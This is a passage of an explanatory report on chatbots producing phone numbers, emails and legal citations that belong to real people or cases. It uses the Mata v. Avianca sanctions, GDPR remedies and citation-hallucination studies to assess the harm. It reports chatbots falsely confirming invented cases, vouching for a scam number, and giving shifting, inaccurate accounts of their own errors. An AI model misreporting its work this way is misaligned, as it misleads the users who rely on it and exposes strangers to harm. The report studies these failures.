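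Automated counts can be wrong in either direction. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an earlier version of its own audit, which had treated 154 references with broken links as hallucinated. In 116 of them, the software had run the DOI together with the text after it, and in 33 it had cut the identifier short. Mistakes like these make working identifiers look dead, which would lower the measured match rate. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations* describes the opposite mistake, in which an AI judge classified a reference's DOI as belonging to a different paper because it was the DOI of the preprint instead of the published article, though both referred to the same work. Errors of this kind would make the match rate look too high.

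We also cannot apply the 64 per cent to published papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) projects that 146,932 nonexistent citations entered four large collections of papers in 2025. Many of these may have no DOI. Authors who click on their links before submitting are also more likely to remove dead links than links that open an article, so the false citations that remain could lead to real articles more often than those a chatbot first produces.

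### How the types compare

Email addresses, like DOIs, follow a few patterns within a practically endless namespace. A common first and last name at a large free email provider is probably taken, because many people share the name and choose the same format. At a small company, the same address exists only if someone by that name has an account there. Luo and colleagues' experiment showed that a model can work out real addresses from these patterns, which suggests that its wrong guesses will also resemble common real addresses. But the experiment does not give the share of invented addresses that reach a stranger.

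Researchers could measure the match rate for phone numbers and email addresses by asking chatbots for the contact details of fictional people and checking how many are in use. Software package names need a different approach because researchers usually identify invented ones by their absence from the registry. An invented name that happens to match a real package therefore looks like a correct answer and isn't counted.

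The table ranks identifier types roughly by occupancy. The third column rates the evidence for that occupancy, and the last column covers direct counts of invented identifiers that were already in use.

| Identifier | Occupancy | Evidence on occupancy | Evidence on accidental matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 800 number | 99% of the available range | Strong: official count for 2024 | No direct count in the studies above |
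| PubMed number | High, up to the latest number | Fair: follows from the numbering system | Very weak: 5 of 5 |
| US geographic phone number | 58% of numbers held by phone companies | Strong, but not every assigned number reaches a person | No direct count in the studies above |
| UK landline number | 54% of numbers held by phone companies | Weak: an assumption from 2016 | No direct count in the studies above |
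| Email address | Close to zero overall, high for common names at large providers | Weak: reasoning only | No direct count in the studies above |
| DOI | Close to zero | Fair: follows from the format | Limited: 21 of 33, some perhaps remembered |
| 160-bit cryptocurrency address | 7 in 10^40, if a billion are live | Strong arithmetic, assumed number of live addresses | No direct count, but a chance match is practically impossible |

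## What happens to people whose contact details an AI gives out by mistake?

When a chatbot gives out someone's phone number by mistake, the owner usually learns of the chatbot's role only if a caller explains it. In most known cases, therefore, somebody sent a screenshot or the owner was a journalist. These cases give little idea of how often the mistake happens, but they offer some clues to how the chatbots came up with the numbers.

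### The train helpline

In June 2025, Barry Smethurst asked Meta's WhatsApp assistant for the helpline of TransPennine Express, a train company in northern England, and it gave him a stranger's number. Fabbri reports in *Meta's Chatbot Shares Private Phone Number by Mistake* that the assistant contradicted itself repeatedly when Smethurst objected. It first said it had taken the number from a database by mistake. Later it denied using a database and said the number was a string of digits generated to look like a British mobile number.

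Neither explanation is good evidence of what happened. A chatbot explains a mistake the same way it made it, by continuing the text plausibly, and it keeps no record of why one digit was more likely than another. When a user accuses it of leaking private data, an apology for leaking it becomes a plausible reply, and after further questions a denial does too.

More usefully, a Meta spokesperson pointed out that the number's owner had published it on his website, and that its first five digits matched the real helpline's. The company also said it doesn't train its AI on the numbers people use to register for WhatsApp.

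Two simple explanations each make one of these facts unlikely. The model may have remembered a stranger's number, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence for the first five digits to match the helpline's, since British mobile numbers begin with 07 and there are at most 1,000 possibilities for those five digits. Or the model may have remembered the helpline's first five digits and guessed the other six. That would explain the match, but most people don't put their mobile number on a website, so a guess would seldom produce a number that was on one.

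A mixture of the two would explain both facts. The model may have started the helpline's number correctly, then continued with the digits that followed the same first digits elsewhere in its training text. Meta has not confirmed this, and outsiders cannot check it.

The number's owner told reporters that no train passengers had called him. He was more worried about what else the assistant might produce, and asked whether it could generate his bank details. If those details have never been online, a model could generate them only by chance, and nothing would connect them with his name.

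### A journalist and a software developer

Repetition in the training text probably explains why Meta's chatbot kept giving strangers the phone number of Rob Price, a Business Insider journalist. People in several South American countries had asked the chatbot for its phone number so that they could add it to WhatsApp groups. It gave them Price's work number, which they saved as "Meta AI". Futurism reported that Price had written roughly 300 stories that mentioned Facebook and included the number, as journalists often do to invite tips. If the model was trained on those stories, the number would have appeared near the name of Meta's best-known product hundreds of times in its training text. Meta's spokesperson accepted that the number might have come from public training data. This looks like a misattributed identifier, although Price could never get the chatbot to repeat the mistake.

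In March 2026, Google's Gemini gave out Daniel Abraham's phone number as the support line for PayBox, an Israeli payment app. Abraham, a software developer in Israel, had no connection with the company, and his number had appeared online only once, in 2015. When people asked Gemini again, it gave other wrong numbers.

The old post is only weak evidence that Gemini had memorized the number, because many people have posted a phone number somewhere in the past ten years, and a random guess that reaches a working phone will often reach one of them. The changing answers also fit guessing better than memory. However, Novak, summarizing an article by Eileen Guo in MIT Technology Review, writes that Abraham started getting more than one customer service call. If Gemini chose the digits evenly, it would be unlikely to give two callers the same made-up number independently. Repeating the original question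 many times, with web search on and then off, might have shown whether Gemini was guessing or remembering, but only on the version that made the mistake.

Guo's article also covers the danger that people will use chatbots to look somebody up on purpose. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) describes continuing research on this by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva. Chatbot companies have some safeguards against such searches. When Novak asked five chatbots for his own number, Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused, and Grok still refused when he pleaded that it was a matter of life and death.

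Those safeguards don't protect someone in Abraham's position. A request for a journalist's private number looks like a threat to privacy, so a chatbot can refuse it. But a request for a payment app's support line looks harmless, and the same company's chatbot can answer it with an unrelated man's number.

### The Spanish engineer

The fullest account of repeated wrong calls comes from Spain. In *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono...*, Pérez Colomé (2026) describes the case of Fernando, a 39-year-old engineer who kept his surname out of the press. In August 2026, an angry woman messaged him on WhatsApp to demand a refund from an online pharmacy because her order was eight days old. When he explained that he was a private individual, she apologized and sent a screenshot of Gemini Flash, a fast version of Google's model, listing his number as the pharmacy's.

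By October Fernando had received at least eight calls and messages. One person wanted a used mountain bike, another asked about an order of mangoes in Toledo, and a third wanted to know where to bring a car for cleaning. When Fernando could trace the mistake, the source was nearly always Gemini Flash. The exception was ChatGPT, which had given his number, next to some text in Cyrillic, to a Russian man looking for work as a cook. The man thought he was writing to a restaurant.

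Fernando has had the line since 2021 and suspects that a company had it before him. Linda Petrini, who works on AI safety, told El País, the Spanish newspaper that first published the story, that she thinks it plausible that the chatbots found the number on web pages that link it to businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggested to the newspaper that the models may have generated it without any such page. According to Radar Digital, he reasoned that language models do not produce digits perfectly at random, so some combinations recur. Google also called the error a possible hallucination.

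Chance alone can't explain eight contacts. Suppose that in those three months people contacted 10 million made-up Spanish mobile numbers, which is surely too many, and that the chatbots had spread them evenly over 100 million possibilities. The average number would get 0.1 contacts. The expected number of people who would get exactly eight is then

10⁸ × e^(−0.1) × 0.1⁸ / 8! ≈ 0.00002

so the chance that this would happen to anyone in Spain is about 1 in 44,000. This assumes that all eight contacts came from chatbots, which Fernando could not confirm in every case.

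This calculation doesn't rule out Hernández-Orallo's explanation, because he doesn't assume that the digits are evenly spread. Models asked for a random number between 1 and 100 often give the same few answers, and Gemini Flash could also produce some phone numbers more often than others. The ChatGPT episode is harder for him to explain, since a different company's model would need to produce the same number. That could happen if the number contains an obvious run of digits, like the sample numbers on forms. The newspapers have rightly not printed the number, so their readers can't check whether it does.

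Petrini's explanation also doesn't easily account for the variety of businesses. An old listing for one company would connect the number with one line of business, but Fernando heard from people trying to reach a pharmacy, a clinic, a bicycle shop and a restaurant. Elia (2026), in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular*, also notes how unrelated the businesses were. In addition, a conventional Google search for the number found nothing. A page that gave one number for many businesses would fit better. For example, a web designer might have left his own number in the template he used for dozens of small shops, or a directory might have filled gaps in its listings with a single contact. A common source of this kind still seems the most likely explanation, mainly because two companies' systems gave the same nine digits, but no one has found it.

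### What the callers give away

The mistake also affects the person who makes contact. One of the women who wrote to Fernando thought she was contacting a clinic, so she described her symptoms and the gynecological treatment she wanted. WhatsApp also showed him her name and photograph. He blocked her at once, but another recipient might have kept the message or replied as if he were the clinic. The would-be cyclist sent his height and budget. People tell a business things they wouldn't tell a stranger, and they do so in the first message, before anyone can tell them they have the wrong number.

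Email makes this worse because it delivers everything, including attachments, before the sender gets any sign of a mistake, whereas a caller can hear that a private individual has answered. The recipient's mail server normally returns a message if the address doesn't exist, but if the address belongs to somebody, the sender may hear nothing and assume that the company is slow to reply. Some domain owners also set their server to accept mail for every address at the domain, so a message sent to an address that nobody has ever used can still reach a stranger.

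Ordinary typing errors show how much mail can go astray like this. People writing to US military addresses, which end in .mil, sometimes type .ml, Mali's national domain. In 2023, Johannes Zuurbier, a Dutch businessman who managed Mali's domain under contract, told the Financial Times that he had collected nearly 117,000 misdirected messages since January of that year. They included medical records, travel plans and passwords. Those senders each made the error separately, but a chatbot that gives the same wrong address to everyone who asks about a company could send many customers' inquiries to one inbox, even if they all typed the address as given.

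Companies lose something as well. The pharmacy never received its customer's complaint, and she could reasonably have concluded that it was ignoring her. The cook lost at least some time, and perhaps a chance at a job.

### Numbers planted by scammers

Scammers also place fake customer service numbers online and wait for search engines and chatbots to repeat them. Petrini, quoted in Rueda's *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* (2026), distinguishes Meta's train helpline mistake from cases in which Google's AI summaries displayed numbers planted by fraudsters. Those fraudsters want the calls, and the callers are the victims. A chatbot can also lend credibility to a number found elsewhere. In 2024 a Canadian, Dave Gaudreau, searched Google for a Facebook support line, found a suspicious number and asked Meta's chatbot whether it was genuine. The chatbot said it was "a legitimate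 Facebook support number", according to Willison (2024). Gaudreau was sensible to check, but the chatbot could not verify the number, which led to fraudsters. Heise online's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters* points out that Meta doesn't offer telephone support to users.

### Asking the company to stop

Someone who gets calls because a chatbot gave out their number first needs evidence. The most useful is a caller's screenshot showing the chatbot's name, the date and the exact question, since they may be unable to reproduce the answer themselves. If the answer cites a web page, getting that page corrected is often the quickest remedy, because a chatbot that searches the web will stop finding the number there.

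OpenAI, Google and Meta all accept requests about personal data in their chatbots' answers. OpenAI says in its privacy policy that it may not be able to correct every inaccuracy, and offers to remove the data from ChatGPT's output instead. Complaining through other channels can also work. The messages to Price stopped after he contacted Meta as a reporter asking for comment on a story, but most people can't count on that kind of attention.

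In the European Union, these requests have the force of law. The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, covers any information relating to a person who can be identified, and the UK has kept a nearly identical version. Four of its provisions matter here:

- Article 5 requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.
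- Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.
- Article 17 gives them the right, in certain circumstances, to have data erased.
- Article 21 lets them object when a company relies on its own "legitimate interests" to use their data. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

The right to object matters most when the number is correct but its owner doesn't want the chatbot to give it out. If a chatbot lists an engineer's number as a pharmacy's, the engineer's stronger argument is that the listing is inaccurate, though it is also hard to imagine a compelling reason to keep giving that number to pharmacy customers.

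A company normally has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. The contacts Fernando described also lasted three months in total. Petrini says that he can ask Google and OpenAI to remove the number under the GDPR, but Radar Digital notes that the newspaper didn't report whether he has. If a company refuses or doesn't reply, the person can complain to the national regulator, which Rueda notes is the data protection agency (AEPD) in Spain. The person can also go to court. Article 82 allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the distress need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, although the claimant must still prove it occurred.

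A company would probably fail if it argued that an invented number is not personal data because the model had no information about its owner. The GDPR test is whether somebody could identify the person by reasonably likely means, and anyone who dials the number can ask who is speaking. The claim that the number belongs to a pharmacy is then inaccurate information about the man who answers.

People in the United States have weaker rights. The country has no general federal privacy law. California lets residents ask businesses to correct or delete personal information, but its law excludes information that a person has lawfully made public. The law would probably not help a Californian who had put his number on his own website, as the man in the Meta case had.

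### How regulators have treated wrong answers

European regulators have dealt more with false statements about people than with phone numbers, but the same principles apply. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. One condition for lifting the block was that OpenAI provide a tool for people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, to have false information about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. When the service returned a month later, people could request erasure, but OpenAI told the authority that it could not yet correct inaccuracies.

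In May 2024, a task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, published its views on ChatGPT. It accepted that the purpose of training is not necessarily to produce accurate facts. But it said the accuracy principle still applies to the answers, because users are likely to take them as accurate, including those about individuals. It considered warnings that the output may be wrong useful, but not enough to satisfy that principle. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes gives its user a reason to double-check a phone number, but it doesn't protect Fernando, who never sees the notice and still gets the call.

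The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has tested these rules with complaints. One, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI replied that it could not block the wrong date without also blocking other information about him. A phone number is easier to block than a birthday. A filter cannot simply ban a date that millions of people share, but a complete phone number belongs to one subscriber, so blocking it would inconvenience almost nobody. The company would have to keep the number on a list to block it, which some people who want their data erased may not like.

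A second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, was about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons. The story was false, but it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. As in the train helpline case, the real details in the answer made the invented ones more convincing.

### Why a model cannot simply forget a number

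An employee can find a phone number in a company's database and delete it, but a language model has no such entry. Every training passage adjusts many of the same weights, so no weight holds only the digits of that number. The only certain way to remove the passage's influence is to delete it from the training text and retrain the model from the beginning, which no company will do every time somebody asks.

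Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove one fact from a finished model and keep the rest, which they call unlearning or model editing. These methods often hide the fact instead of removing it. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023), Patil, Hase and Bansal edited facts out of the open model GPT-J, then tried to recover them by rewording the questions and looking for traces of the answers in the model's intermediate calculations. These attacks recovered the deleted information up to 38 per cent of the time. However, the researchers were deliberately trying to extract it, and some of their methods required access to the model's weights. Imperfect deletion might be enough to protect Fernando from a pharmacy customer who isn't trying to get a stranger's number, though not from somebody who wanted to find him.

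Regulators have not fully agreed on whether the law requires changes to the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, because its weights contain only statistical relations between fragments of words. On this view, people's rights apply to what goes into and comes out of the chatbot, so a company can meet its obligations by controlling the output. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious that December, concluding that regulators must assess each model separately and that a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. In the experiments with Pythia, the largest model reproduced more than a tenth of the identifiers exactly, which is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's general claim under the Board's test.

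Deleting a number from the training data helps only if it was there. If Gemini guessed Abraham's number, no training passage is responsible, and a model retrained without the 2015 post would be about as likely to guess someone's number again. It would tend to guess different numbers, which belong to different people. In that case, only checking the output can help, and a later section covers how well such checks work.

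Film studios can fix this problem more easily. *Bruce Almighty* (2003) showed God's phone number without an area code, and people who had that number in several parts of the United States began to get calls. The studio replaced it with a fictional number in the home release. One change was enough because a film shows every viewer the same number, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer each time and can repeat a mistake after it has been corrected.

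### Invented names that match real people

Courts dealt with accidental matches long before chatbots, mostly in libel cases. In 1908 the *Sunday Chronicle*, an English newspaper, published a humorous sketch about visitors to the French town of Dieppe. It described Artemus Jones, a churchwarden from Peckham in London, enjoying himself there with a woman who was not his wife. The writer said he had made up the name, but there was a real Thomas Artemus Jones, a Welsh barrister who had once written for the same newspaper. He was not a churchwarden, did not live in Peckham and had no wife, but friends testified that they had thought the sketch was about him. The jury awarded him £1,750, a very large sum at the time.

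The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the award in *E Hulton & Co v Jones* (1910). It held that the test is whether reasonable readers who know the claimant would think the words refer to him, and that the publisher's intentions are no defense. A later English case, *Newstead v London Express Newspaper* (1940), extended the rule to true stories about somebody else. The *Daily Express* had correctly reported that a Harold Newstead of Camberwell was a bigamist, and another Harold Newstead of Camberwell was entitled to sue. ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake when it gave Novak the number of a different Matt Novak, though this one was legally harmless.

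The reasoning in *Hulton* fits an invented phone number well. The people who would recognize Fernando's number have it saved in their phones, and they are also the people whose opinion of him matters. If a chatbot listed the number as an escort agency's, a friend who saw the answer could well think worse of him. Radar Digital reports a similar concern, that such mistakes can associate a person with activities he has nothing to do with. But most wrong listings, such as giving someone's number as a pharmacy's, are a nuisance rather than libel because they don't damage anyone's reputation.

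English law also now gives more protection to publishers who make honest mistakes. Under the Defamation Act 1996, a publisher who neither knew nor had reason to believe that a false statement referred to the claimant can offer a correction, an apology and compensation. If the claimant rejects the offer, the publisher can generally use the offer as a defense. Since the Defamation Act 2013, claimants must also show that the statement caused serious harm to their reputation or was likely to. Jones would find it harder to win today, though his friends' testimony might still be enough.

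American law differs because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault. A private person must prove at least that the publisher was negligent, while public officials and public figures must prove that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The Court has left some doubt about whether the fault requirement applies to statements on purely private matters. Even so, a newspaper that had taken reasonable care over an invented Artemus Jones would probably win in an American court.

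A court in Georgia applied these rules to a chatbot in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun rights organization. Walters sued OpenAI and lost. The court found that the journalist had not believed the answer, that a reasonable reader would have heeded ChatGPT's warnings about errors, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. It treated the warnings as important evidence in OpenAI's favor, whereas the European task force does not accept such warnings as a substitute for accuracy.

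The result might be different for a wrong phone number. The journalist checked the claim about Walters and discarded it, but Fernando's callers plainly believed what they read, since they acted on it. Negligence would also be easier to prove after a complaint. A company can say it couldn't have foreseen one false listing among billions of answers, but not if its chatbot keeps giving out the number after the company has received a screenshot of the mistake.

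## What happens when a fabricated legal citation leads to a real case?

When a chatbot makes up a court case, the citation usually leads to a real decision in a different case. Anyone who looks up the citation then has to work out whether the lawyer invented a case, mistyped a page number or misread the law.

### Why the page is nearly always taken

A full American case citation gives the volume, reporter and first page, followed by the specific page cited, the court and the year. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton University study, gives the example of *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). "F.2d" is the second series of the Federal Reporter, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts. Each series starts again at volume 1, so 997 F.2d and 997 F.3d are different books. The decision begins on page 762, and page 767, which lawyers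 call the pincite, supports the point they are making. The parentheses give the court and the year.

A law reporter prints one decision after another, so nearly every page belongs to a decision. An invented citation will therefore lead to a real case unless its series, volume or page does not exist. For a test, Liu and colleagues made up a citation that fails in this way, to volume 446 of a fourth series of the California Reporter. Models should rarely produce such citations, because their training text is full of real ones that show how high the numbers go.

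Few pages in a case reporter are the first page of a decision, so an invented citation will usually point to the middle of one. A careful reader can notice this at once.

### The invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had extended the deadline, and it made some up. Avianca's lawyers told the court in March 2023 that they could not find most of them. Schwartz had also failed to find one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, but he testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to get. When the court demanded copies, he and his colleague Peter LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

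In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Judge Castel looked up nine of the invented citations in the case reporters to see what was printed there. Three were for decisions the lawyers had filed, and the other six came from the text of *Varghese*, which cited further invented cases as precedents.

| Invented citation | Real decision on that page | Position of the page in that decision |
|---|---|---|
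| *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | *J.D. v. Azar* (D.C. Cir. 2019) | 49th |
| *Miller v. United Airlines*, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | *Greenleaf v. Garlock* (3d Cir. 1999) | 15th |
| *Petersen v. Iran Air*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | *United States v. ISS Marine Services* (D.D.C. 2012) | 1st |
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* (11th Cir. 1984) | 1st |
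| *Gen. Wire Spring Co. v. O'Neal Steel*, 556 F.2d 713 (5th Cir. 1977) | *United States v. Clerkley* (4th Cir. 1977) | 5th |
| *Hyatt v. N. Cent. Airlines*, 92 F.3d 1074 (11th Cir. 1996) | Two brief orders (11th Cir.) | Both are on that page |
| *Zaunbrecher v. Transocean*, 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | *Witt v. Metropolitan Life* (11th Cir. 2014) | 10th |
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States* (11th Cir. 2008) | 3rd |
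| *In re BDC 56 LLC*, 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | *In re 652 West 160th LLC* (Bankr. S.D.N.Y. 2005) | 12th |

All nine invented citations lead to real decisions. Castel gives the real decision's year for eight of them, and it always matches the year in the invented citation. The court also matches in five of the nine. Volumes appear in date order, and the Federal Reporter usually groups a volume's decisions by court, with the Eleventh Circuit near the back. A model that has seen many genuine citations can therefore learn which volume and page numbers go with which years and courts, without knowing any particular case.

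Two of the nine seem to be garbled versions of real citations. *Zicherman* and *BDC 56* are the names of real cases, found at 516 U.S. 217 and 330 F.3d 111, but ChatGPT gave each the right volume number in the wrong reporter.

The citation for *Petersen* had three identifiers, and each led to a different case. The Federal Supplement page belongs to *ISS Marine Services*, the docket number belongs to a suit called *Cummins-Allison v. Kappos*, and the Lexis number belongs to a criminal case in Michigan. A real decision's identifiers all lead to that decision, so this mismatch is strong evidence that the case is fabricated.

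The judges named in the invented decisions are also real. ChatGPT attributed *Varghese* to Adalberto Jordan of the Eleventh Circuit, sitting with Robin Rosenbaum and Patrick Higginbotham, though Higginbotham belongs to a different appeals court. It attributed *Miller* to Barrington Parker and *Petersen* to Reggie Walton. *Miller* is about a real 1991 plane crash in Colorado, and one of the airline's lawyers is named Alberto Gonzales, like the former US Attorney General. But Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish" and noted that it begins with a man's wrongful death and then discusses a passenger who missed a flight because of overbooking.

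Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist". As with Meta's train helpline, the chatbot's account of its own answer didn't show whether the answer was true. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the mistake soon after Avianca's lawyers questioned the cases.

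### A bail appeal in Texas

A month later, a Texas appeals court ruled on a request from a man jailed awaiting trial to cut his bail from $400,000 to $15,000. The argument in his lawyer's brief cited five cases, three of them published. In *Ex parte Lee* (Gray, 2023), the court found that none of the three exists as cited and that each citation leads to a page inside an unrelated case.

The prosecutors had traced all three citations. *Ex parte Vasquez*, 248 S.W.3d 454, leads to the eleventh page (the tenth by the prosecutors' count) of a dispute arising from a divorce. *Ex parte Clayton*, 592 S.W.2d 494, leads to the seventh page of a property case, and *Ex parte Martinez*, 340 S.W.3d 642, to the fifth page of another divorce case. The property case and the second divorce case are from Missouri, whose decisions appear in the same reporter, the South Western, as Texas decisions.

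As in *Mata*, the year in each invented citation matches the year of the real decision on the cited page. The names also match published opinions of the state's highest criminal court, *Ex parte Vasquez*, *Ex parte Clayton* and *Ex parte Martinez*, but those opinions concern other matters. "Ex parte" followed by a surname is a standard title for such applications, so a made-up title has a good chance of matching a real case. The real *Martinez* decision of 2011 is in volume 330, ten volumes from the volume in the invented citation, which could be partial memory or coincidence.

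Nobody proved that the lawyer had used AI. Gray thought AI might have written the argument, but the court had no information about how the brief was written. The similarity to the *Mata* citations makes the suspicion reasonable.

Including these three, all 12 traced citations led to a real decision, nine of them to the middle of one. The sample is tiny and comes from only two cases, but given how reporters are laid out, we would expect much the same result from a larger sample.

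### Five kinds of wrong citation

Liu and colleagues sorted the false citations that courts have described into five types:

- The cited case does not exist. A man representing himself in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which corresponds to no real case.
- The name and the citation belong to different cases. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a number from the Westlaw database that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.
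- The case is right but the pincite is wrong, so the cited page does not support the point.
- The quotation is wrong. Texas Standard's *A legal filing by the Houston Housing Authority is full of fake* quotations reports that one filing contained 11 made-up quotations from real cases.
- The case is real and the citation correct, but the decision does not support the argument.

A citation can have several of these faults, and *Varghese* does not fit neatly into one type. No real case has its name, which suggests the first type, but its citation leads to a real decision, which suggests the second. The study defines a mismatch as a name and a citation from two different real cases, which would exclude *Varghese*. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a shorter account by the same researchers, requires only that the citation lead to a different case from the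 one named, which would include it. Counting accidental matches requires this broader definition, because the study's definition can group them with citations that lead nowhere.

In the last type, the citation correctly identifies a real case that does not support the point it is cited for. *Varghese* also cites several real decisions by their correct names and numbers. One of them is about penalties for lawyers' misconduct and does not discuss the bankruptcy rule for which *Varghese* cites it. A reader who looks up that citation will find the right case but must read it to discover the error.

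Liu and colleagues do not report how common each type is in real filings. Their data set contains 1,107 false citations, of which 416 misrepresent what a case decided, but these figures reflect how they built it. They put most of the errors into old briefs themselves, then added several hundred false case summaries written by language models. Their nonexistent citations use implausible volumes, reporters or pages, so they are easier to catch than those in *Mata*, where the volumes and pages were real.

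### Whether newer models invent fewer cases

To test whether the problem is going away, Liu and colleagues took court filings that contained invented citations and wrote 92 prompts of the kind that might have produced them. They gave these prompts to eight models, each of which had at some point been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They then looked up more than 8,000 citations in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free collection of court decisions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if there was no such case or if the name did not match the case at that citation. One answer, for example, gave *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* a page that belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

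The hallucination rate fell from around 25 per cent for the earlier GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 per cent for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has about a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at the lower rate and a 74 per cent chance at the higher one. Errors probably cluster in certain briefs, so the real figures would be somewhat lower.

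The reason for the increase is unclear. Newer models cite more cases per document, but that alone would not raise the percentage that are false. Nor does the obscurity of the cases obviously explain why GPT-5.1 did worse. Obscure cases are harder to recall, and GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions that other courts had cited more than 500 times, but a GPT-4o model cited the least famous cases, with a median of 105 citations. The experiment stops at GPT-5.1, so it does not show how the models of late 2026 would do.

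In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) tested what models can recall without a search tool. They turned 1,000 real court decisions into short questions of the kind a lawyer might ask, then asked 21 models for the cases the court had cited. The score combines the share of a model's citations that were on the court's list with the share of that list that the model found. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80 out of 100.

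The 93 per cent of citations that did not match were not necessarily all made up. A court may cite a dozen cases or more, and a model that named a different case got no credit, even if the case was real and relevant. Chen and colleagues had reviewers sort a sample of the unmatched citations into invented and genuine cases, but they do not report how many of each there were.

Their other, more informative measure is the share of answers scoring 40 or less that still named a specific case instead of expressing uncertainty. This share was above 94 per cent for 20 of the 21 models and 89 per cent for the other, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. A lawyer who gets a poor answer from one of these models will therefore seldom get a warning with it.

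### Costs to courts, clients and judges

Castel points out that when a citation is invented, the opposing side has to spend money exposing the deception and the court has less time for other work. An invented citation that leads to a real decision can take longer to deal with, because it looks the same as a human mistake. While testing citation-checking software, Liu and colleagues found more than ten typing errors in briefs filed before chatbots were in use. One brief gave 216 F.3d 659 for a case at 276 F.3d 659. A reader who lands in the wrong decision must therefore search for the cited case by name, court and date before concluding that it does not exist.

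Clients can lose their chance to make a real argument. In *Ex parte Lee*, the court held that the inadequate brief gave it nothing to review, and it left bail at $400,000. The lawyer received no penalty. Genuine precedents might not have persuaded the court either, but the client never found out. It is hard to say whether Mata lost anything, because Castel dismissed his claim as filed too late on the same day he fined the lawyers, and there may have been no good case law to cite.

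People without a lawyer are especially at risk. They accounted for about 60 per cent of the American cases known by June 2026, according to *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), from the University of North Carolina's law library. Many of them cannot afford Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial databases, and some do not know that a chatbot can make up a case.

Real judges and companies may also be linked to rulings that never happened. A reader of *Varghese* would conclude that Jordan had written a nearly incoherent opinion and that China Southern had gone bankrupt. Castel had the lawyers write to each judge falsely named as the author of an invented opinion, enclosing that opinion and his order. He did not order them to apologize, because he thought a forced apology would not be sincere. He also worried that someone might defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt that it was real.

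### Invented cases in judgments and databases

An invented case does more damage if a judge repeats it, because later lawyers can cite the judgment as their source. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce case because it relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. In October 2025, federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi told a senator that their staff had used AI tools to draft rulings that the judges later withdrew because of errors.

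Even a judge who exposes an invented case can spread it. Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his order, watermarked with an instruction not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both included the full text when they added the order to their collections, and turned the citations in it into links, as they would for a genuine decision. Within a few days they had replaced the text with an image, so that people could read the false opinion but not search it or click its citations.

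Both databases have also occasionally linked an invented case to the real decision at the same citation. Software that links by volume and page alone will do this, because those numbers identify the real case. The link makes the invented case look genuine, as a working DOI does for an invented article.

In June 2026, Lexis began adding a notice to the top of some decisions, warning that the decision "contains references to unverifiable citations that may be invalid" and that Lexis has not altered them. Westlaw warns readers that such citations probably came from an AI tool used by one of the parties, not from the court. Lexis also plans to label what is wrong with each suspect citation, including cases where a fictional case name is attached to a real but unrelated citation. If Lexis applies these labels consistently, they could provide the first large count of accidental matches in court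 papers.

By June 2026, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, as a warning in a case about a lawyer's misconduct. But lawyers and judges had good reason to recognize that name, and an invented case from a less famous dispute would be easier to miss.

### Counts and penalties

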